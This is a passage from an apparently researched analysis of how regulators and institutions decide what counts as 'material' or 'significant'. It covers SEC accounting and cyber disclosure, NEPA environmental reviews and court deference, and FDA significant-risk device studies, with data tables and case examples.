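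In the draft, Thompson also looked at share prices. Over the month of the announcement, investors reacted worse to suspect corrections than to other quiet corrections. After adjusting for the materiality criteria, Thompson found that they reacted about as badly to suspect corrections as to Big R restatements. Over three days, reactions to suspect and other quiet corrections did not clearly differ, so investors seem to have needed time to work out what a quiet correction meant.

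Acito and his colleagues studied the reasons companies give for judging errors immaterial. The SEC's staff sometimes write to a company to ask for its reasons, and later publish the correspondence. The three researchers read the replies to 108 such letters, about errors that companies disclosed between 2009 and 2015. Companies acknowledged in three quarters of the replies that the error had changed at least one period's earnings by 7.9% or more, and in half that it had changed them by 23.7% or more. In about 40% of the replies, they conceded that at least one of SAB 99's nine factors counted against them. Sara Lee, the food company, wrote 13 pages to explain why errors that changed its net income by more than 5% in several reporting periods would not have influenced a reasonable investor, and the staff did not write back.

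When an error was a high percentage of earnings, companies often explained that earnings had been unusually low. This can be a fair point, since an error of $1 million is 2% of a $50 million profit but 100% of a $1 million profit. Earnings were abnormally low or close to zero in about half of the periods in which the error exceeded 5%. But Acito and colleagues judged 17% to 26% of the claims about low earnings suspect after comparing them with the company's other periods, and the SEC challenged none of them. It challenged about 16% of all replies for any reason.

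The SEC tends to ask about hard cases, so the 108 replies make companies look more lenient than they usually are. In the wider Audit Analytics data, errors exceeded 5% of earnings in only about 26% of the years that companies corrected by "little r" restatement. The researchers found limited evidence of deliberate manipulation and thought the SEC's deference was defensible. Still, a manager who reads the published letters will learn that the SEC usually stops asking questions after a long, candid explanation.

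These studies start from errors that companies admitted. *Revealing Corporate Financial Misreporting* (Curtis, Donelson and Hopkins, 2019) examines an error that many companies never admitted, the backdating of stock options. Companies recorded options as if they had granted them on an earlier day when the share price was lower, which made the options more valuable to executives and understated their cost. Nearly nine in ten of the firms that appeared to have done this on a material scale did not restate their accounts. Those that did restate had more independent boards, and their chief financial officers were less likely to have taken part in the backdating. Backdating was often deliberate, so ordinary mistakes surely come to light more often, but the difference between firms that restated and those that did not fits the view that a personal stake affects the decision.

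But pressure from a reviewer can lead companies to judge more errors material. In April 2021 the SEC's staff publicly urged special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), shell companies that raise money to buy a business, to re-examine how they accounted for warrants. Many SPACs then corrected their accounts. Mondaq reports 1,470 restatements in 2021, of which 62% were Big R. Excluding SPACs, the share was 24%. Together with RSM's figures, this implies that nearly three quarters of the SPACs' restatements were Big R. Their errors may have been unusually large, but their managers also knew that the SEC was looking at warrant accounting.

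Investors can learn something even from errors that really are small. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2021), in *Immaterial Error Corrections and Financial Reporting Reliability*, found that corrections of immaterial errors had become more common since about 2004. In a University of Arizona summary (2021), Choudhary calls such errors an "equal or better indicator" of potential reporting problems than errors serious enough for a restatement. A company that considers only whether the error itself matters can miss signs of problems with its controls.

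### Cyberattacks that companies reported too readily

The SEC's cyber rule, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, took effect on 18 December 2023. Its four-business-day deadline starts only when a company decides that an incident is material. Companies could take a reasonable time to decide, but many filed quickly. *Form 8-K Item 1.05 Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends* (Morrison, 2024) cites an analysis by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton of the first 11 companies to file. Eight filed within four business days of detecting the incident, and nine identified no material impact.

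Some of those incidents may still have been material, because a company can know that an attack is serious before it knows the extent of the damage. Other companies had clearly filed to be safe. V.F. Corporation, whose filing drew the first letter from the SEC's staff, wrote that it had not yet determined whether the incident was reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances. The staff asked for more information, and V.F.'s amended filing named no further material impacts.

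The consequences of calling something material help to explain why companies treated the word so differently. A company that calls an accounting error material has to disown its accounts. A company that reported a cyberattack under Item 1.05 could add that it expected no material impact, which reassured investors and protected it against accusations of delay. Companies still have reasons to play down attacks. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) describes Flagstar, a bank that reported an attack in January 2021 and wrote that it had no evidence of access to customer information. According to the SEC, the bank had learned the day before that the attackers had taken customers' names and social security numbers. Flagstar paid a $3.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also found that the bank's procedures gave no guidance on how to assess materiality or who should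 do it.

In May 2024 the SEC's staff asked companies to stop over-reporting. Gerding (2024), in *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, encouraged them to keep Item 1.05 for incidents they had found material, and to use another heading, such as Item 8.01, for the rest. If every incident appeared under Item 1.05, investors might take trivial attacks for serious ones and serious ones for trivial. The Supreme Court had worried about much the same thing in *TSC*. The statement had no legal force, but over the next two months the staff sent 14 letters to companies that had filed under Item 1.05. Debevoise counted the filings on either side of it:

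| Companies reporting a cyber incident | Before 21 May 2024 | From then to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Under Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| of these, named a material impact at first | 2 | 5 |
| Under Item 8.01 | 6 | 28 |

Companies made between four and five disclosures a month before the statement and about five a month after it, when most were under the other heading. The share of Item 1.05 filers that named a material impact at the outset rose from 12% to 56%. Within months, a staff statement and some letters had changed how companies used the rule, although its wording stayed the same.

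The staff may have narrowed the threshold as well as making the filings more orderly. In July 2024 AT&T reported under Item 1.05 that hackers had stolen call and text records for nearly all of its customers, although it had not determined whether the theft would materially affect its finances. It argued that an incident could be material even if there was no material impact to disclose. The staff disagreed. If a company must identify an impact before it uses Item 1.05, it can keep an attack whose damage is hard to estimate under the voluntary Item 8.01 for longer. Three companies started under Item 8.01 and later moved to Item 1.05.

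Five banking trade groups petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind Item 1.05. In April 2026, SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, joined the others in asking the SEC to drop a companion rule on yearly reports about cyber risk. According to LexBlog, the associations believe Item 1.05 leads to premature disclosure. If the SEC keeps it, they want it to cover only incidents that cause "actual harm" and material disruption.

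American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (2026) reports the trade groups' security argument that filings help attackers find weakened companies. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says it is "a stretch" to claim that a filing gives attackers a roadmap, since companies do not have to reveal which weakness the hackers used. The banks have a stronger argument about ransom talks. Erez Liebermann, a Debevoise partner whose firm helped prepare a letter urging repeal, points out that the attacker learns from a filing that the victim considers the theft material, which strengthens the attacker's hand. Dalton replies that without the rule investors could not see how often serious attacks happen or how well a company handles them.

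American Banker also reports that 29 companies filed under Item 1.05 in the two years after the staff's statement, while 50 used the voluntary route. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, has opened a broad review of what companies must disclose, and one of the commissioners who voted against the cyber rule in 2023 is now in the majority. The rule was still in force as of early December 2026. The SEC's November proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), deals with executive pay.

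## When is an environmental effect "significant" under NEPA?

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, requires a detailed study of "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". It covers projects that a federal agency funds or permits as well as those it carries out, so a company that wants to lay a gas pipeline may have to wait for a study. Agencies judge whether a project's effects are significant, much as managers judge whether an accounting error is material. Managers seldom have to explain that decision in public, but agencies usually have to publish their reasons, and people who disagree can sue.

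NEPA allows an agency to go ahead with a project that will do severe damage, as long as it has studied the effects and considered alternatives. Behimer and Courchesne's *NEPA Without CEQ* says that nobody has ever successfully challenged the substance of an agency's decision under the act. The word "significantly" therefore determines how much study an agency must do, how long the project waits and how much chance the public has to object.

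### The three levels of review

An agency first checks whether the project belongs to a category of actions that normally have no significant effects. Repairing an existing building or putting up signs in a national park may qualify for one of these categorical exclusions, which take days or weeks. If no exclusion fits, and the agency expects no significant effects or is unsure, it writes an environmental assessment (EA), a shorter study to determine whether the effects would be significant.

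If the EA shows that the effects fall below the threshold, the agency can issue a finding of no significant impact (FONSI), which explains why and ends the process. Otherwise it must prepare an environmental impact statement (EIS), a fuller study that examines alternatives more broadly and involves the public more. An agency that expects significant effects from the start, for example from a new highway or a large mine, can skip the EA and start with an EIS.

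Few projects reach the third level. *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found no readily available government-wide data on most reviews. GAO therefore relied on the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA, which estimated that about 95% of reviews were exclusions, fewer than 5% were EAs and fewer than 1% were EISs.

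*NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) has since analysed about 31,500 reviews of energy projects and found that agencies used categorical exclusions for 91% of them. The paper's records of exclusions and EAs are nearly complete for only two agencies, the Department of Energy, which used exclusions for 96% of its reviews, and the Bureau of Land Management, which used them for 87%. Many exclusions cover research grants or administrative tasks, and the count does not show whether the agencies used them correctly.

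| | Categorical exclusion | EA | EIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reviews (CEQ's estimate, 2014) | about 95% | under 5% | under 1% |
| Usual time, low-carbon energy projects | days or weeks | 10 months (median) | 33 months (median) |
| Legal time limit since 2023 | none | 1 year | 2 years, or 3 if extraordinarily complex |
| Legal page limit since 2023 | none | 75 | 150, or 300 if extraordinarily complex |

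Appendices don't count toward the page limits. After Congress set the limits, the average energy EIS shrank from 317 pages to 269, but 35% of the newer ones were still longer than 300 pages. By older estimates, EISs of all kinds took between four and five years on average.

An EIS is also expensive. Government Executive's *It's Hard to Know How Much Agencies Are Spending* (2014) gives a median cost of $1.4 million at the Department of Energy between 2003 and 2012, based on payments to contractors. Large projects would take longer to study under any system, but an agency that can justify a FONSI avoids much of this cost and delay, and the agency itself decides whether a FONSI is justified.

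### The dispute over a Manhattan jail

Congress did not define "significantly", and CEQ's first guidelines did little to help, so the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to work out a meaning itself in *Hanly v. Kleindienst* (1972). The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, was adding two towers to a courthouse in lower Manhattan, one for offices and one to hold about 449 prisoners. People who lived or worked nearby sued to make GSA write an EIS.

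In its first ruling, the court accepted GSA's short memorandum for the offices, but it wanted GSA to consider riots, crime, traffic and parking for the jail. GSA responded with a 25-page assessment that described dark recessed windows, a 20-foot wall around the rooftop exercise area and four delivery trucks a day. GSA again concluded that the effects would not be significant.

When the case returned, the majority called the word "significantly" "amorphous". Almost every major project does some harm, the judges reasoned, so Congress must have added the word to require more harm than that. They told agencies to consider both how far a project's effects would exceed those of existing uses in the area and how large the effects would be in absolute terms, including what they add to existing harm. These factors can conflict. One more highway in an area full of roads usually matters less than the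 first road through a park, but one more factory in an industrial zone may make the pollution intolerable.

The jail's effects looked insignificant on both counts. A larger jail, with about 1,200 prisoners, already stood within a few blocks of the apartments, and the city's zoning allowed prisons. The court still sent the case back, because GSA had made no finding about crime and had not made clear whether drug users would come to the building for treatment. It also held that an agency must notify the public and accept evidence before it decides that effects are insignificant.

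Chief Judge Friendly dissented. He wrote that "significant" can mean anything from "not trivial" to "momentous", and he thought Congress had intended something near the lower end. He saw no reason to give "dominating weight" to an agency's reading of the word when that reading would spare the agency work. He also predicted that the majority's procedures would turn the threshold decision into "a kind of mini-impact statement". This would be too burdensome for trivial projects, and in doubtful cases agencies would be tempted to use it in place of an EIS. The majority replied that his test, which asked whether effects were "arguably" significant, was no clearer.

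CEQ estimates that EAs now outnumber EISs by at least four to one. That ratio fits Friendly's prediction, but it could also be this high if most projects that don't qualify for a categorical exclusion were fairly harmless.

### Context and intensity

In 1978 CEQ issued regulations for the whole government, and these defined the word. The Council on Environmental Quality (2015) was still using the same definition 37 years later. It told agencies to consider "context", meaning the effects on society as a whole, the region, the interests involved and the locality, and "intensity", meaning how severe the effects are. Ten factors bore on intensity:

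1. Benefits as well as harms, since a project could be significant even if it did more good than harm.
2. Public health or safety.
3. Unique features of the area, such as wetlands, parkland or prime farmland.
4. How far the effects were likely to be "highly controversial".
5. How far the effects were highly uncertain, or involved unique or unknown risks.
6. Whether the project might set a precedent for others with significant effects.
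7. Whether small effects would add up to a significant one when combined with those of related projects.
8. Historic places and important scientific or cultural resources.
9. Endangered species and their critical habitat.
10. Whether the project threatened to break an environmental law.

The definition gave the factors no weights and did not say how many had to be present. The fifth factor made uncertainty about a project's effects a reason for the full study, so an agency could not assume a project was safe because it had no evidence of harm. The seventh stopped agencies from splitting a large project into small pieces and finding each one insignificant.

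Courts had to settle what several of the factors meant. The majority in *Hanly* read "controversial" in the earlier guidelines as a dispute about the size or nature of the effects, while Friendly thought it included fierce local opposition. The majority's reading has lasted. In February 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld a Forest Service plan for a herd of wild horses in Oregon, writing that "mere opposition" does not make a project controversial. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, summarises that case and another in which the same court applied the same factors and ruled against the agency.

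The second case concerned a federal programme to kill predators that attack livestock in Nevada, including in wilderness areas. The agency expected to use 600 pounds of lead ammunition and had not considered whether the lead would build up in particular places. It also used cyanide devices. It had not addressed recent research that questioned whether killing predators works. The Ninth Circuit cancelled the EA and the FONSI. In the horse case, the Forest Service had discussed the existing research and given reasons for its conclusions, and this seems to have mattered as much as the severity of the effects. In practice, the ten factors were largely a checklist of subjects on which an agency needed a defensible answer.

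### Five changes in five years

CEQ left the definition alone for four decades. Then, between 2020 and 2025, the government changed NEPA's rules five times.

| Year | Changed by | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CEQ, under President Trump | Replaced context and intensity with the "potentially affected environment" and the "degree" of the effects, and the ten factors with a list of four |
| 2022 | CEQ, under President Biden | Restored the study of indirect and cumulative effects, but not the old test of significance |
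| 2023 | Congress | Wrote the three levels into the statute, required an EIS for "reasonably foreseeable" significant effects, and set the page and time limits |
| 2024 | CEQ, under President Biden | Brought back context and intensity, with a revised list of factors |
| 2025 | CEQ, under President Trump | Rescinded all of its NEPA regulations |

Congress used the word "significant" again in 2023 but still did not define it. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Bipartisan Permitting Reform Implementation Rule* (2024) brought CEQ's regulations into line with the new statute. It also dropped controversy from the list of factors and added effects on tribal treaty rights and on communities with environmental justice concerns. Finally, it limited "significant" to adverse effects, so a project with large benefits and little harm no longer needed an EIS.

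In late 2024 a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many cases against federal agencies, said that CEQ had never had the power to issue binding regulations. CEQ had relied on an executive order by President Carter, and the judges held that a president cannot make law that way. President Trump revoked Carter's order on 20 January 2025, and CEQ's rescission of its NEPA regulations took effect on 11 April.

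No government-wide definition of "significant" has replaced the old one. In 2026 agencies work from the statute, earlier court decisions and their own procedures, which many rewrote in summer 2025. The Departments of Agriculture and Defense replaced their branches' separate rules with department-wide ones, and the Department of the Interior moved most of its procedures into a handbook. Behimer and Courchesne report that in September 2025 CEQ recommended that agencies voluntarily rely on the regulations it had just rescinded. The new procedures generally give agencies more discretion, and many drop the separate analysis of cumulative effects, according to WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026). Without that analysis, an agency can more easily judge a series of small projects one at a time.

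### Changing the project to avoid the study

An agency can also change a project until its effects fall below the threshold. If a planned road would destroy a wetland, the agency can move the road and then find that the remaining effects are insignificant. Lawyers call this a mitigated FONSI. An AI company does something similar when it adds safeguards to a model so that the model can be released. GSA's wall and darkened windows in *Hanly* served the same purpose, as did the government's letter promising the court that the jail would not run a drug maintenance programme. The court still asked for a formal finding, and observed that a proper record would stop GSA from later changing the building's use without considering the consequences. In 1982 the D.C. Circuit accepted a mitigated FONSI for exploratory drilling in Montana's Cabinet Mountains, where the Forest Service had imposed measures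 to protect grizzly bears.

The Forest Service tried a similar argument for sheep grazing in Colorado's Rio Grande National Forest. Domestic sheep carry a pathogen that can devastate herds of wild bighorn sheep. In 2013 and 2015 the agency closed larger grazing areas in the forest because it considered the risk to the bighorns unacceptable. In 2017 it decided to open new areas, the Wishbone allotments, although its model again predicted a high risk of contact between domestic and wild sheep. The agency lowered the rating to "moderate", citing the terrain, the length of the grazing season and the precautions herders would take. It issued a FONSI in March 2018.

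In 2025 the Tenth Circuit ruled against the Forest Service. As Danko and colleagues recount, the agency had no scientific support for adjusting the model's result in this way, and no evidence that the precautions could keep the animals apart where the model predicted a high risk. The agency had reasoned that the measures ought to help, but the court wanted data. It did not demand perfect data, though, and rejected the argument that the agency should have waited for fuller tracking records on the bighorns.

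The case for mitigated FONSIs is that NEPA requires agencies to describe environmental damage but not to prevent it. An agency that writes a full EIS for a road through a wetland may still destroy the wetland. If it moves the road to avoid writing an EIS, it preserves the wetland and avoids perhaps two years of work. The threshold therefore protects the environment better when agencies try to stay below it than when they cross it, provided the mitigation measures are effective and the agencies carry them out.

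Critics object that an agency gets its finding of no significant impact as soon as it promises mitigation, though the measures may take years to carry out. The public also has less chance to scrutinize the promise. In a case about forest thinning in Washington State, the Forest Service cut the project by 69% after a wildfire and released the final environmental assessment without a new comment period. The Ninth Circuit held that the agency did not need to offer one.

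Evidence on whether agencies keep these promises is poor. GAO found that agencies do not routinely track how many EAs they write, so there is no government-wide count of the FONSIs that depend on mitigation or of the measures that agencies completed. Court cases provide only examples, such as a February 2025 decision in which the Ninth Circuit faulted the Forest Service for assuming, without support, that staff would promptly repair broken barriers and road closures meant to keep vehicles off unauthorised routes. CEQ's 2024 rule required an agency that relied on mitigation for a FONSI to make the measures enforceable and write a plan to monitor them, but those requirements ended with the other regulations in 2025.

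### Why assessments grew longer

Early environmental reviews were typically under ten pages, according to historians cited in *NEPA Narrowed* (Dobkin 2025). NEPA has no provision for lawsuits, and agencies had little reason to write more. That changed in 1971, when the D.C. Circuit ruled in a nuclear power plant case that judges would strictly enforce NEPA's procedures.

A court that reviews a FONSI looks mainly at the record the agency had when it made the decision. The court can send the case back over any subject missing from that record, as one did over crime in *Hanly*, so an agency's lawyers will want the EA to mention everything an opponent might raise. Adding a few pages takes little time compared with a lawsuit, which by one estimate lasts a median of 23 months. In 1981 CEQ advised agencies to keep EAs to about 10 to 15 pages. The EA for New York City's plan to charge drivers who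 enter Manhattan ran to nearly 4,000 pages, and New Jersey still sued, arguing that the plan needed an EIS.

The New York document is far from typical. Zapatka and Landau found that 83% of energy EAs completed after the 2023 law fit within 75 pages, not counting appendices, and that average length had barely changed, probably because most EAs were already short enough. Even so, a 60-page EA is several times as long as CEQ intended, and closer to the "mini-impact statement" that Friendly feared than to a quick check on whether a bigger study is necessary.

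In a passage that Mondaq quotes, the Supreme Court blamed intrusive court rulings for leading "litigation-averse agencies to take evermore time and to prepare ever longer EISs". Agencies face the same pressure when they prepare EAs. They write documents to survive a lawsuit, and these are not always the most useful ones for an official choosing between two routes for a road.

### How closely courts check the agency

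A challenger's chances in court depend on what the challenger has to show about the project and how far the judge defers to the agency. The Ninth Circuit became known for setting a low bar for what challengers must show. Under its "substantial questions" test, they need only raise substantial questions about whether a project *may* have significant effects, not prove that it will. The agency must then give a convincing explanation of why it will not. The Supreme Court had rejected "might" for investors in *TSC*, but the Ninth Circuit accepted the similar word "may" for the environment, where a mistake can do permanent harm.

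In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), the Supreme Court addressed how much judges should defer to an agency on significance. The Army Corps of Engineers was building a dam in Oregon when new documents suggested that the dam might do more harm than the Corps' EIS had predicted, and opponents wanted a supplementary study. The Court treated the significance of the new information as a factual question requiring technical expertise, so a judge could overrule the Corps only if its decision was "arbitrary or capricious", the standard the Second Circuit had used for FONSIs in *Hanly*. The Corps still had to consider the new information carefully, but where experts disagreed it could rely on its own, even if a judge found the others more persuasive.

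A court can apply both *Marsh* and the "substantial questions" test by asking whether the agency was arbitrary in concluding that no substantial question remained. How strict this review is depends on the judge. In their paper *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, Schiff and Yates (2025) complain that some lower courts enforced NEPA so zealously that it became a way to kill projects, although the Supreme Court has never ruled for a NEPA challenger. Both work for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates against environmental regulation, but the Supreme Court made much the same complaint in the case they discuss.

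*Seven County* (May 2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, had already prepared an EIS of more than 3,600 pages, including appendices. The parties disagreed about the scope of the EIS, not about whether the railway's effects were significant enough to require one. They disputed whether the board also had to study the extra drilling that the railway would encourage in the basin and the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. The D.C. Circuit said that it did. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0, holding that NEPA does not require an agency to evaluate the effects of separate projects.

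Five justices went further and called for "substantial deference" to any agency choice within "a broad zone of reasonableness". The Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Unanimous Ruling in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* explains that the other three, led by Justice Sotomayor, would have decided the case only on the ground that drilling and refining lay outside the board's authority.

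The majority also left agencies to decide "whether and to what extent" to prepare an EIS, and said that courts should be at their "most deferential" when an agency decides what qualifies as significant. Behimer and Courchesne object that "most deferential" comes from a 1983 case about storing nuclear waste, in which the Court was describing predictions "at the frontiers of science". Many judgments about significance, such as whether a jail will bring more traffic, do not involve frontier science.

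That summer, in Page, Pidot and colleagues' *The Future of NEPA Review* (2025), lawyers disagreed about how much the decision would change. Justin Pidot, a former general counsel of CEQ, thought that most of it repeated what the Court had said for decades. Fred Wagner, who had represented the railway's supporters, expected courts to cite it for decades. Kirti Datla, who had represented the environmental groups, pointed out that the Court never identified a passage where the D.C. Circuit had deferred too little, which left other judges without an example to follow.

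### Deference reaches the FONSI

*Seven County* concerned an EIS, but lower courts soon applied it to EAs, in which agencies decide whether an effect is significant. In *Cascadia Wildlands*, opponents of a Bureau of Land Management project in the habitat of the marbled murrelet, a threatened seabird that nests in old forests, argued that the new deference covered only EISs. The Ninth Circuit disagreed and found the Supreme Court's teaching "fully applicable" to an EA, as Thomas (2025) reports in *Thus Far, Lower Courts are Honoring the Supreme Court's NEPA Course Correction*. Other courts had done the same by June 2026, according to *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, 2026).

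There is a reasonable argument for deferring to a FONSI as much as to an EIS. Judges review EAs and EISs under the same "arbitrary or capricious" standard, and a biologist's view of murrelet habitat is just as expert in a shorter document. But an agency that has written an EIS has already accepted that the effects are significant and studied them at length, while an agency issuing a FONSI is explaining why it should not have to. A court that defers equally to both gives the agency the same benefit of the doubt on less evidence, when the agency has the strongest interest in the answer.

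Danko and colleagues counted the NEPA decisions that federal appeals courts issued in 2025. Subtracting the later cases from the year's total gives the figures for the months before *Seven County*:

| Appeals decisions in 2025 | Agency won | Mixed result | Agency lost | Won outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before *Seven County* | 11 | 5 | 3 | 58% |
| After *Seven County* | 11 | 1 | 0 | 92% |
| Whole year | 22 | 6 | 3 | 71% |

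The pipeline cases do not explain the change in how often agencies won. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves gas pipelines, won all eight of its cases, four before the decision and four after. Without those cases, agencies won 7 of 15 before and 7 of 8 after. The mix of cases could still account for some of the change. There are also few cases, and they include only disputes that reached an appeal.

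Over the whole year, agencies won outright 83% of the cases about an EIS but only 60% of the 15 about an EA, so FONSIs were evidently easier to challenge successfully. All six of the EA cases that agencies lost in whole or in part, including those about predators in Nevada and sheep in Colorado, were decided before *Seven County*.

WilmerHale counted 44 decisions that applied *Seven County* over a full year, including those of trial courts, and agencies won more than 80% of them. Courts have sometimes deferred to an agency's unexplained limit on the scope of a study by inferring where the agency must have drawn the line. Agencies still lose when they leave out something basic. One trial court in Washington State threw out a Forest Service analysis because its maps and plans were too vague for the public to comment on. Even when an agency loses, courts increasingly let the project continue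 while the agency repairs the study, so it risks less by relying on a weak FONSI.

Few decisions face this test. The appeals courts issued 471 NEPA opinions between 2006 and 2025, about 24 a year, and the Ninth Circuit wrote nearly half of them. The risk of a lawsuit varies widely between agencies. Dobkin cites an estimate that opponents sued over 30.8% of the Forest Service's EISs but only 1.9% of the Department of Energy's. Most of the rulings since *Seven County* concern reviews done under the old regulations, so judges have only begun to consider what "significant" means under the procedures that agencies have since written.

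## Who decides whether a medical device study carries significant risk?

Under NEPA an agency judges its own project, and a court may review that judgment later if somebody sues. In a medical device trial, the sponsor, usually the company that makes the device, first decides whether the study poses significant risk to participants. If the sponsor says it does not, an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on human subjects, has to agree before anyone enrols. The FDA can overrule both. Courts play almost no part, so sponsors and boards learn what "significant risk" means mainly from the FDA's published lists of example devices.

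### The definition and what depends on it

The definition, in eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions*, has four parts. An experimental device is a significant-risk device if it has the "potential for serious risk" to a participant's health, safety or welfare and

1. is meant to be an implant,
2. is meant to support or sustain human life,
3. is of substantial importance in diagnosing or treating disease, or in otherwise preventing harm to health, or
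4. presents such a risk in some other way.

The fourth part of the definition covers any device with the potential for serious risk, so it includes everything in the first three. Those three don't widen the definition, but a board can use them to identify devices that may qualify. An implant is a significant-risk device only if it also has that potential. The word "potential" sets a low threshold, much like the Ninth Circuit's "may" in environmental cases, so a board does not have to find that serious harm is likely.

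| | Significant risk | Not significant risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve the study | the FDA and an IRB | an IRB |
| What the sponsor must argue | a full application to the FDA, covering the study plan, earlier tests and manufacturing | a brief explanation to the IRB of why the risk is not significant |
| Participants' informed consent | required | required |
| Records and reports | the full set | a reduced set |

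The full application is for an investigational device exemption (IDE), which exempts a device from rules that would otherwise stop a company from shipping it before the FDA allows its sale. PolicyRisk's *FDA Wants Your Thoughts on Medical Device Paperwork* reports the FDA's estimate that sponsors file 288 applications and plans a year and spend an average of 80 hours on each. The 80 hours cover only paperwork, and a sponsor may also have to wait while the FDA asks for more information or changes to the plan.

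The law treats a study without significant risk as if the FDA had already approved an application for it. UCSF's checklist *Complying with FDA Abbreviated Investigational Device Exemption (Abbreviated IDE) Requirements* (2025) notes that the sponsor makes no formal submission to the agency. The FDA may therefore never learn of the study if nothing goes wrong. The sponsor must still monitor the study, avoid promoting the device and report unexpected serious harm.

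### From the sponsor to the board to the FDA

A sponsor that thinks its study carries significant risk applies to the FDA. If it thinks the risk is not significant, it explains why to the IRB, which can agree or disagree. An IRB that disagrees must tell the researcher running the study and, where appropriate, the sponsor, and the study cannot begin until the FDA approves it. A sponsor or IRB that is unsure can ask the FDA, and the FDA can also decide on its own initiative that a sponsor must apply. The FDA's decision is final in both cases.

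If a board wrongly accepts a sponsor's claim that a study is low risk, the study goes ahead and nobody else has to review it. The opposite mistake costs the sponsor time, but the FDA then reviews the study and can correct the error. Most of the system's protection therefore depends on boards being willing to disagree with sponsors.

Federal rules try to make boards capable of that. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), which summarised the rules for Congress, says a board must have at least five members with varied backgrounds, including a scientist and someone from outside science, and no member may have a conflict of interest with the project. But the board itself may be a business. Most boards used to belong to universities and hospitals, but by 2009 independent boards, which are separate from the organisations whose research they review, were doing a growing share of the work.

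### Fixing a meaning with examples

*Significant Risk and Nonsignificant Risk Medical Device Studies* (2006), the FDA's guidance for sponsors, researchers and boards, explains the threshold and lists devices that fall above and below it. A new pacemaker or heart valve is on the significant-risk list, while ordinary dental fillings are on the nonsignificant-risk list. For a device on neither list, the board has to reason by analogy. In Kaplow's terms, the lists work almost like a rule for the devices on them and leave a standard for the rest.

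The lists are only a starting point, because a board judges the whole study. Stanford's *Medical Devices*, a guide for the university's researchers, tells them to base the decision on the proposed use of the device and "not on the device alone". Contact lenses show the difference. The guidance puts daily-wear lenses on the low-risk list and extended-wear lenses, which people keep in overnight, on the significant-risk list. Suppose that a company has developed a new lens material:

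- In its first study, volunteers wear the lenses during the day and take them out at bedtime. The company tells the board that the risk is not significant, and the board can reasonably agree.
- In a second study, volunteers sleep in the same lenses. Overnight wear makes serious eye infections more likely, and these can permanently damage sight. The study now has the potential for serious risk, and the company must apply to the FDA.
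- In a third, volunteers again wear the lenses only by day, but a surgeon takes a small sample of tissue from the eye to see how it has responded. The board must count the risk of the surgery as well, because volunteers undergo it only for the study. The lenses are on the low-risk list, but the study may not be low-risk.

Under the guidance, a board also judges the total risk, not just the risk added to that of an existing device. The guidance gives the example of a modified version of a pacemaker already on sale. The modified pacemaker might be safer than the old one, but the study still carries significant risk because any pacemaker can seriously harm a patient if it fails. The board may consider the improvement when it decides whether to approve the study, but not when it decides which category the study belongs to. An AI company's uplift test, by contrast, measures only what a model adds.

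Lists of examples can go out of date, and the FDA's dates from 2006. It replaced a 1998 version and updated the examples, and the FDA still listed it as final guidance in February 2026. The legal wording has been just as stable. FDA's *Medical Devices Quality Management System Regulation Technical Amendments* (2025) made only editorial changes to the device-study rules, which took effect in February 2026. A draft from October 2026, described in RAPS's *FDA drafts guidance on submitting IDEs via eSTAR ahead of transition*, covers how sponsors should file applications electronically. It would not change which studies need FDA approval.

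If the threshold has drifted in those twenty years, it has drifted in the way boards and FDA staff apply it.

### How much do boards disagree?

The best evidence on how consistently review boards judge risk concerns a different threshold, which they apply to research with children. Under federal rules, a board may approve a study that offers the child no direct benefit only if the risk is "minimal" or a "minor increase" over minimal. The rules define minimal risk by comparison with the risks of daily life and routine examinations. A device study can pose more than minimal risk without posing significant risk, and Stanford's guide warns researchers not to confuse the two thresholds.

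In *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004), Shah, Whittle and colleagues surveyed 188 board chairs by telephone and asked them to classify research procedures performed on healthy 11-year-olds. Four in five of the chairs had served on a board for at least six years.

| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
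| One blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Electromyography, a test of muscles and nerves | 9% | 44% | 41% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |

(Some chairs answered "don't know", so the rows do not add up to 100%.)

A single blood draw was the only procedure in the survey that a majority of the chairs called minimal risk. They split almost evenly on whether a board could approve electromyography that offers the child no direct benefit.

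The drug study is the most revealing item because the question gave the probability of death and ruled out any other side effect. Chairs could disagree only about whether a 1 in 100,000 chance of death is much worse than the risks of daily life. Shah and colleagues note that a car trip across town at rush hour carries about the same risk for a child. By that comparison, the 59% who would have refused the study were stricter than the definition. The comparison isn't decisive, since a parent might accept a risk to get a child to school but refuse the same risk for research. But the regulation refers to the risks that children ordinarily face, and the chairs evidently had very different ideas of what those are.

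Chairs who said they relied on the definition were more likely to rate several procedures as risky, including the blood draw. Shah and colleagues suggested that chairs lacked data on the risks of research and daily life, and also blamed the wording of the rules, which give no benchmark for a "minor" increase.

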